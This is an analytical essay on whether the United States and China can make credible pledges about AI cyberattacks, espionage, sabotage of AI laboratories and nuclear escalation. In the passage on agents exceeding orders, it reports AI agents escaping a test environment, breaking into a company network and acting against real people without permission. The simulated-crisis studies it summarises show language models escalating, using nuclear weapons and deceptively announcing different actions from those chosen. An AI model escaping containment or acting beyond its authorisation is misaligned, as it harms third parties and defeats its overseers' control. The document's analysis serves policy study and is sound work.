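By late 2026, AI models could carry out complex intrusions without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model had first completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the two models had their safeguards switched off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The test therefore does not show that the models could disable a closely watched power grid, let alone a nuclear command network.

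AI also makes attacks faster and cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker could afford to try many targets at once. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

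These abilities are spreading. The AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A pledge between the United States and China would not bind the criminals and smaller states that use such models.

Wider access also makes attribution harder. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use the same AI hacking tool, so finding it in a network does little to identify the attacker. For now, these tools exploit familiar weaknesses and are easy to detect, but the centre warns that future versions may be harder to detect.

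AI agents can also exceed their orders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In July one escaped its test environment and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). In an incident at the AI Security Institute, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. None of these was a government operation, but they show how an agent sent to spy might do damage that nobody ordered.

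### Could a pledge survive accidents and unknown attackers?

Acton describes two other ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. Malware could spread by accident from a conventional military system to a nuclear one, or a state could blame its opponent for a third party's attack. Similar incidents have happened outside nuclear networks. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The United States and Britain took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics and left false clues that pointed to North Korea.

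If a pledge ended at the first apparent breach, it would probably not last long. Suppose both states keep their word, but each year there is a 30% chance that a criminal, a third country or a stray AI agent causes an incident that looks like a breach. The pledge would then have only a 3% chance of lasting ten years. If investigators could clear the rival in nine out of ten such incidents, the yearly risk would fall to 3%, and the pledge would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years.

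Investigations take time, and a victim can wait for the results only if it can still retaliate later. A country that has lost power in several cities can usually do so, so a pledge on infrastructure can work fairly well even when attribution is slow. A country that thinks it is losing control of its nuclear weapons may feel it has only minutes. Schneider and colleagues recommend building command networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that no single attack can disable them. This would give the victim more time and make attackers less confident, and overconfidence was the greater danger in their wargame.

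Accidents need their own rule. A government could promise to report a runaway AI agent at once, stop it and help repair the damage. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in 2026 could carry such reports. But a government would hesitate to report an agent that had been on a secret mission, because the report would reveal the mission's targets and methods. To discourage governments from falsely claiming that an attack was an accident, the victim could accept that claim only if the attack stopped quickly and did little lasting harm.

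A state could also forbid its AI agents to act without human approval inside any network that controls infrastructure or nuclear weapons. This would slow its operations, and rivals could not check whether it was following the rule. But the state would have a reason to follow the rule even if its rivals did not, since an attack that nobody ordered could still start a war.

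## Could states promise not to spy on or sabotage each other's AI laboratories?

A government would give up more by promising to leave a rival's AI laboratories alone than by promising not to attack its power grid, which it has little need to do in peacetime. Spying on the laboratories could show the government whether it was ahead or behind and let it copy useful work. If it became frightened enough, it could also try to halt the rival's progress through sabotage.

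### Watching, stealing, recruiting and sabotage

Watching a laboratory means finding out what its models can do, how much computing power it has and what it plans to build. Theft means taking something usable, such as chip designs, software or a model's weights. Recruiting can be open, as when a company hires a competitor's researchers, or secret, as when an intelligence service persuades an employee to spy. Sabotage damages the laboratory's work, for example by corrupting a training run, cutting power to a data centre or bombing it.

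A promise about laboratories is more likely to cover theft or sabotage than spying or hiring. International law does not generally forbid spying in peacetime, and great powers have shown no willingness to give it up. Companies would also resist a ban on hiring each other's staff. Governments have instead tried to keep their own experts at home. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets.

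However, an intruder's aims are as hard to determine in a laboratory as in a power grid. A hacker who can read a laboratory's plans can often copy its models too, and can ruin its experiments if able to change its files.

Sabotage can also be hard to distinguish from accidental failure, because large training runs often fail on their own. While training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, and attributed most of them to hardware. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had maliciously interfered with the training of a research model. There seems to be no well-documented case of one state sabotaging another's AI laboratory, but a successful attempt might look like a series of hardware faults.

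### Cases and accusations in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented theft involved an insider. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

Other cases are less certain. Leavy (2026) reports in *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October for allegedly bugging a conference room used by executives. The device was a $14 Chinese-made circuit board, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Anyone can buy such a board, so its origin is almost no evidence of who, if anyone, was behind the plan.

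Spies also approach people outside the laboratories. The security company Proofpoint found that a China-aligned group had gone after the login details of people who work on AI policy, writing to them under the names of someone at Anthropic and someone who used to work in the White House (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). *China AI Espionage* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes an American intelligence warning that China uses companies, private citizens, hacking and "honey traps", or seduction, to obtain AI and chip technology. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by hiring from the intelligence services (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

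The largest dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer's model gains some of the strong model's abilities without a break-in or access to the weights. Many companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

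China called the accusations unfounded. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

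American companies have also published evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six companies. Large-scale copying therefore very likely took place, but how much it contributed is harder to judge. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's wider AI sector. Some details of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September.

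A promise between governments might not stop distillation, because the agencies allege only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, not that it gave the orders. The boundary between defence and sabotage is also unclear, because the agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. A Chinese company that trained on those answers might end up with a worse model, and its government might call that sabotage.

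### When spying reassures a rival

Theft reduces the leader's advantage, which can make a race more dangerous. A leader with years to spare can slow down for safety, but one whose work leaks to its rival within weeks may feel it has no time to do so. Governments also find it harder to cooperate after one discovers another's spy.

On the other hand, a state that can steal its rival's best models has less reason to fear them. IAPS suggests that if China could keep stealing American model weights even while AI was rapidly improving itself, the United States might never gain a decisive lead, and China would not need to attack. This would work only if China had enough computing power to use the stolen models. Such theft also gives American companies little reason to pay for research that their rivals will get for free.

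Spying on a rival's AI laboratories can reassure a state without giving it the rival's technology. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is secretly making a bid for dominance, and it would sabotage the rival's laboratories if it put the chance above 20%. Without intelligence, it would sabotage them. The table shows what it would put the chance at if it had spies and they reported nothing unusual.

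| Quality of intelligence | Chance of a secret bid, after a quiet report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No spies | 30% | Sabotage |
| Spies who catch 60% of bids, with false alarms 40% of the time | 22% | Sabotage |
| Spies who catch 90% of bids, with false alarms 10% of the time | 4.5% | Wait |

Without good spies, the government attacks every time, and 70% of the time its rival was making no such bid. With good spies, the chance that it attacks an innocent rival falls to 7%. Weak intelligence does not help in this example, because a report of no bid from an unreliable source does not reassure the government enough to stop it from attacking.

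In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union in effect agreed to protect a form of spying. They promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check the other's compliance, and not to hide forbidden weapons from them. A similar promise could cover satellites that look for large data centres, which draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. However, satellites cannot show what a model is learning, and hackers who could find out might also steal the model.

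### What atomic spies did for the Soviet Union

Fewer than one in a thousand people who worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, spied for the Soviet Union. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The second copy reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not an American trick. The Soviet Union copied the design for its first test in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

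Historians disagree about how much time this espionage saved. David Holloway estimated that Soviet scientists, though excellent, would have needed another two or three years without it. Michael Gordin points out that they checked the stolen material so laboriously that they may have saved little time, though it made them surer of success. Even a small gain could have mattered. Joseph Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention, but he agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter it. The communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea also influenced him.

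Spying did political damage too. The exposure of the physicist Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the already small chance that governments would put nuclear weapons under international control. But Hall, who had volunteered to spy at 19, still argued in old age that he had been right because an American monopoly would have been dangerous. Someone at an AI laboratory could come to believe the same about a monopoly on superintelligence, so a government might obtain secrets without recruiting anyone.

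The nuclear case suggests that espionage matters most when the leader's advantage rests on a few ideas that a spy can write down. Stolen ideas will help less if AI progress depends mainly on computing power. Some expertise is also hard to steal, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying. But AI is vulnerable in a way the bomb was not, because a model's weights are the finished product and can be copied. A thief who copies them and has the chips to run the model gets the equivalent of a working bomb as well as its design.

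The search for spies can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, over unproven allegations of disloyalty. He later led the development of China's missiles. AI laboratories that exclude researchers because of their nationality could similarly send talent to their rivals.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The closest precedent for a promise not to steal from AI companies is an agreement that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They did not promise to stop spying for national security. The agreement set up regular meetings between ministers and a hotline for complaints, but it did not provide for inspections.

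Neither country had to give up anything it admitted to doing. The United States said it did not steal secrets for its companies, and China had always denied stealing them for its own. China also had a reason to agree quickly, because American officials had let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

Intrusions fell sharply, but most of the fall came before the agreement. The American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for its government. It counted about 60 compromised networks in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in the middle of 2014.

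The decline has several other possible explanations. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, which showed that it could identify individual culprits. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and may have wanted to stop military hackers from selling stolen secrets on the side. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, so some of the decline may have come from hackers taking more care to avoid detection. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers down, but it cannot have started a decline that began more than a year earlier.

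China never fully complied. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to enter at least seven American companies in the three weeks after the agreement. In 2018, as a trade war began, a senior official at the National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. That December the United States charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security.

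The agreement is only moderately encouraging for AI. It suggests that a government can change its behaviour for a few years when it faces a credible threat of sanctions. This threat was better than retaliation in kind because it did not require the United States to steal anything. But the agreement depended on telling commercial theft from national-security spying, and for AI that distinction has nearly disappeared. The same model can write advertisements and plan air strikes, so a government caught stealing it could say it was studying a military threat.

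### The case for threatening sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that states will spy on or sabotage each other's AI laboratories. This is the argument behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens the survival of other states, so those states would rather sabotage the project than let it finish. They conclude that no state, knowing this, would openly bid for dominance.

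Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such sabotage is feasible because the most advanced models need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. They say protecting all of this would take time and money that a state would rather put into the race.

Sabotage could also escalate in steps. IAPS lists possible Chinese actions against the United States in order of severity:

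1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Deniable damage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
3. Assassinations of leading researchers
4. Missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
5. Nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure
6. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the lower steps would be enough. Under their proposal, states would explain in advance what they would do and when, and would gradually replace spying and sabotage with agreed inspections. The threat of sabotage would give a reluctant government a reason to accept the inspections. Without such agreements, states might end up sabotaging each other, as in Root's one-shot game.

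### Why critics think the threat would fail

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack to show both sides when a response is justified. AI progress is more gradual, and a state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the proposal with the standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated limit and a believable threat, and finds that it does not yet meet them.

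A rival's progress is also hard to observe, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. A new algorithm might let a laboratory leap ahead without building anything a satellite could see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but think the race creates that danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM.

Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that either country could carry out the threat, because neither can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that obeys it loses its superintelligence project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish first. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would search the other's laboratories for signs of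 danger and might strike because of a mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an "intelligence recursion" is a usable limit. It begins when AI systems carry out AI research without any people involved. They cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

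The example is weaker than it looks. It is unclear how large an attack would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would notice a nationwide blackout. An intelligence recursion would happen inside a company's computers, and outsiders would have to judge whether its researchers were still making the important decisions. A laboratory that kept a few people in charge could truthfully say it had not crossed the line.

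Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they argue that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. It can slow the project, force the rival to spend money on protection and push it towards less dangerous methods. A rival that hardened its laboratories and refused all talks would also reveal something about its intentions, though states might harden their laboratories simply because others had threatened to attack them.

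Proponents of MAIM deny that it is aggressive. They argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. A no-first-use pledge could treat that bid as the first move, but the state carrying out the sabotage would decide when the bid had begun. A government that had only fallen behind could use the same argument to justify an attack.

IAPS estimates about a 25% chance that Chinese sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI by at least six months. This figure is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then sabotage American AI development, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The numbers are one researcher's judgment, but they are useful because they separate questions that people often combine, such as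 whether China would attack and whether an attack would work.

### Did the Gulf strikes set a precedent?

Data centres have already come under physical attack. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings, cut power and set off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage. Iranian media later portrayed the Bahrain site as a deliberate target that supported the enemy's military. It is less clear whether Iran aimed at both of the Emirati sites.

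These strikes set a precedent for treating commercial data centres as targets in war, but they are weak evidence for MAIM. Iran was already under attack, and the data centres were in countries without nuclear weapons and provided ordinary cloud services. Nobody has shown that Iran was trying to stop the development of advanced AI, or that the strikes delayed it. A strike under MAIM would hit the homeland of a nuclear power in peacetime, which is far more dangerous.

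The strikes may still make such an attack easier to imagine. IAPS had judged that physical attacks on civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behaviour, which is now harder to defend. A pledge would also have to specify whether it applied during a war, since a data centre that helps an army choose targets may itself be a lawful target. The United States and China could promise not to attack each other's AI industries in peacetime and still expect to lose some data centres in a war over Taiwan.

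Amazon's experience also shows that dispersing services can be adequate against fires and power cuts but not against an enemy that can strike several places on the same day. The company had divided its Emirati services among three separate groups of data centres so that customers could cope with the loss of one, but the drones disrupted two.

### A promise not to pre-empt

Mazarr proposes what he calls a mirror image of MAIM. The United States and China would each formally commit not to attack the other's AI industry to stop it from getting ahead. The United States could make this official doctrine and be open about how it was carrying it out. Mazarr thinks this promise could support further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who want to use AI to make biological weapons.

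The promise would ban sabotage but allow monitoring. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI, so that it can identify who is behind an attack and notice when a capability is advancing unusually fast. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind. A state that is confident it can follow its rival's progress and keep up has less reason to break the promise.

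Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that AI progress will be gradual and uneven. If he is right, no single moment would let one state disarm the other, and he thinks neither government currently behaves as if such a moment were near. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this forecast. They think an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a state that had promised not to pre-empt might have to watch its rival become unbeatable, and few governments would keep their promise in that position.

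Resilience would be the main support for the promise. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, defending and hardening the rest, and keeping spare capacity. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, not on both sides constantly threatening to strike first.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on the same history for their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. They would make the American AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. A state that can counter its rival's new weapons does not have to destroy the laboratories that might produce them. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it,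 so a government could follow it without China's agreement.

### Why hardening makes the promise easier to keep

Suppose an attacker gains 20 from stopping a rival's project and loses 8 in the conflict that follows, whether or not the attack works. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 40% chance of success. Suppose also that the attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, that each attack succeeds or fails independently, and that the project can continue at any site that survives.

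| Sites that could continue the work alone | Chance of stopping the project | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 8 |
| 3 | 51% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 33% | −1.4 |

A state that promised not to attack would give up an option worth 8 if the other side's project had a single site, but nothing if it had five. With five sites, the promise would also be easier to believe, because keeping it would be in the state's own interest. Hardening each site has a similar effect. If the attacker's chance of success at each one fell from 80% to 60%, two sites would be enough to remove the attacker's expected gain.

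American hardening therefore makes a Chinese promise more believable, and Chinese hardening does the same for an American one. Hardening also gives the victim of an apparent attack time to investigate, since a laboratory that loses one site out of five has not lost the race. It might make sabotage not worthwhile even without a promise, but a promise could still stop intelligence agencies from preparing attacks that their rivals would discover and misread.

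Dispersal helps only if the surviving sites can do the work. If a training run needs five data centres at the same time, an attacker can stop it by disabling any one of them and is almost certain to succeed. Chip supply is a similar weak point. Nearly all the most advanced chips come from a few factories in Taiwan, and new factories take years to build, so even a country with widely dispersed data centres could be unable to replace the chips it lost.

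Protecting AI projects from sabotage could also frighten the rival it is supposed to calm. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that it could look like a drastic escalation, since a state planning a bid for dominance would do the same. The rival might attack before the work was finished. IAPS notes that supporters of MAIM should want laboratories to stop short of maximum security, so that other nations can still see what they are doing and reach them with cyberattacks instead of missiles.

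A state could reduce this danger by protecting its industry from attack while leaving it visible. Thick walls, spare power supplies and backup sites do not have to be secret. A government could announce where its largest data centres are, leave them visible to satellites and let inspectors measure how much computing power they use, while strictly protecting the model weights. The state would lose some of the safety that comes from hiding, and each site would need more protection because an enemy would know where to aim. This approach would work best if both countries adopted it at about the same pace, since the one that finished first could attack with less fear of retaliation.

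## What have the United States and China promised about AI and escalation?

A country whose AI industry can survive an attack has time to investigate before it responds. Commanders in a military crisis may have much less time, and AI could leave them even less. Most of the joint promises the United States and China have made about military AI address this danger by keeping people in charge of decisions, but none of them limit who may strike first.

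### How AI could widen a war that nobody chose

Two automated systems could fight each other before any person understood what was happening. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai describes a case where one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese and American scholars had imagined combat becoming too fast for people to control. The Chinese scholars called this a battlefield "singularity", and some of the Americans called it "hyperwar".

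Stock markets have had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall, but nobody could impose such a pause on two armies.

False warnings of attack predate AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. AI might prevent some false alarms by comparing data from many sensors. But no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, and it might fail in conditions that the simulations left out.

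A government could also mistake an AI accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warns that a country harmed by a malfunctioning or hijacked system might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered an attack.

Finally, AI could give leaders bad advice. An officer might ask a language model to list possible responses to an enemy's move, and a model that often suggested threats or attacks could make them seem normal. As with the target lists in the Iran campaign, requiring a human to decide would not prevent this.

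People also misread each other when AI isn't involved. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation with American and Chinese participants. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team interpreted its actions as preparations for combat.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first detailed tests of how language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three situations: a peaceful start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

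All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. They also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. The four models trained to be safer rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without that training.

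Simple changes can make a model much less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the peaceful-start scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They did not measure whether this restraint kept the countries from achieving their other goals.

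In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied longer contests between newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and then secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of a strategic nuclear attack. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender.

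One of Payne's results seems to count against promises of restraint. GPT-5.2 usually held back in games without a deadline, and its rivals came to predict this and exploit it. It lost all four of those games against other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight.

But the rules favoured aggression. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won the game. A restrained player therefore lost ground even if its restraint would have prevented a war in real life. The results show how models respond to such incentives, but they are not independent evidence that restraint fails.

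The game also included random accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew the increase was unintended. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a large nuclear campaign. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that chance made GPT-5.2 look more dangerous than Claude. This is a fair objection to ranking the models, but accidents do not explain why the models so often chose nuclear options.

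*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that a model's choice can depend on the language it reasons in. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent and win at no risk. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five other models launched in at least two-thirds of runs in every language.

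*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, gives a less alarming picture. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

| Study | Task | How often models chose to use nuclear weapons |
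|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Control eight countries for 14 days | At most 0.21% of actions for safety-trained models, and about 7% for the other |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model | At least once in 95% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move, with no risk of retaliation | Between 0% and 100% of runs, depending on the model, situation and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

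### What can these games tell us?

Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the 2% found by Jensen and colleagues is a share of single answers, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. An average game in Payne's study had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest of the difference may come from the rules, the deadlines and the way each side's escalation provoked the other. A model that looks safe when it answers one question may therefore behave differently in a long crisis.

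The best-supported finding is that a model's advice often changes when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the crisis prompts, some of the same model's answers recommended a nuclear threat or attack and others recommended something milder. A government that consulted a model about whether to keep a pledge might get the opposite advice by asking again.

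Existing promises also seem to influence the models. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. Some models also rejected a simple choice between cooperating on arms control and refusing to, and all 14 such answers in the sample proposed conditional cooperation instead.

None of these games can show how likely AI is to cause a real nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences, and all are older than the best models of late 2026. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, though they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Real advisers would also use models with their own instructions, access to secret documents and people checking their work. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and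 Reddie (2026) criticise the "alarming headlines" about bloodthirsty AI that such experiments have produced.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise about AI and nuclear weapons in August 2022. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, President Donald Trump's administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The promise has survived a change of president, although it required the United States to give up little.

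The word "informing" covers the work that leads up to a decision, such as judging whether an incoming missile is real. The commitment does not prohibit AI from helping with that work, but it requires people to remain involved in the critical parts. It binds the three governments only politically, and nobody inspects their nuclear forces to check compliance.

The US State Department published a wider declaration on the military use of AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. It calls on states to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control", test it properly and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version repeated the 2022 nuclear commitment, but the revised version omitted it. By late 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia. It is not legally binding and has no system of inspections.

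According to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), China had little to gain by bargaining over human control of nuclear weapons because the United States had already promised it unilaterally and would only have been asking China to do the same. If this were the only factor, unilateral restraint would have weakened America's bargaining position.

Four months later, however, President Xi Jinping joined President Joe Biden in affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Earlier American restraint had not prevented an agreement. But the statement covers only the decision, while the 2022 commitment also covers informing and executing it. China could use AI to analyse warnings or draw up attack plans with little human involvement and still keep its word. The statement appeared in official summaries of the meeting, not in a treaty, and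 did not provide for any checks.

Other nuclear powers have made similar promises in different words. Russia told a conference in 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, but it opposes including "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term lacks a clear legal definition. India and Pakistan also support human control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some version of the promise, all except Israel and North Korea.

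### The talks and promises of 2026

American and Chinese officials held a formal dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then let it lapse for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to start a new one when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the two presidents met again in Washington that September, American officials announced plans for a line to report AI incidents, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

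The United States and China described the September meeting differently (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In its summary, China said that the two governments "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that "AI must be kept under human control". The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". These plans commit the governments to talk but do not forbid any weapon or use of AI.

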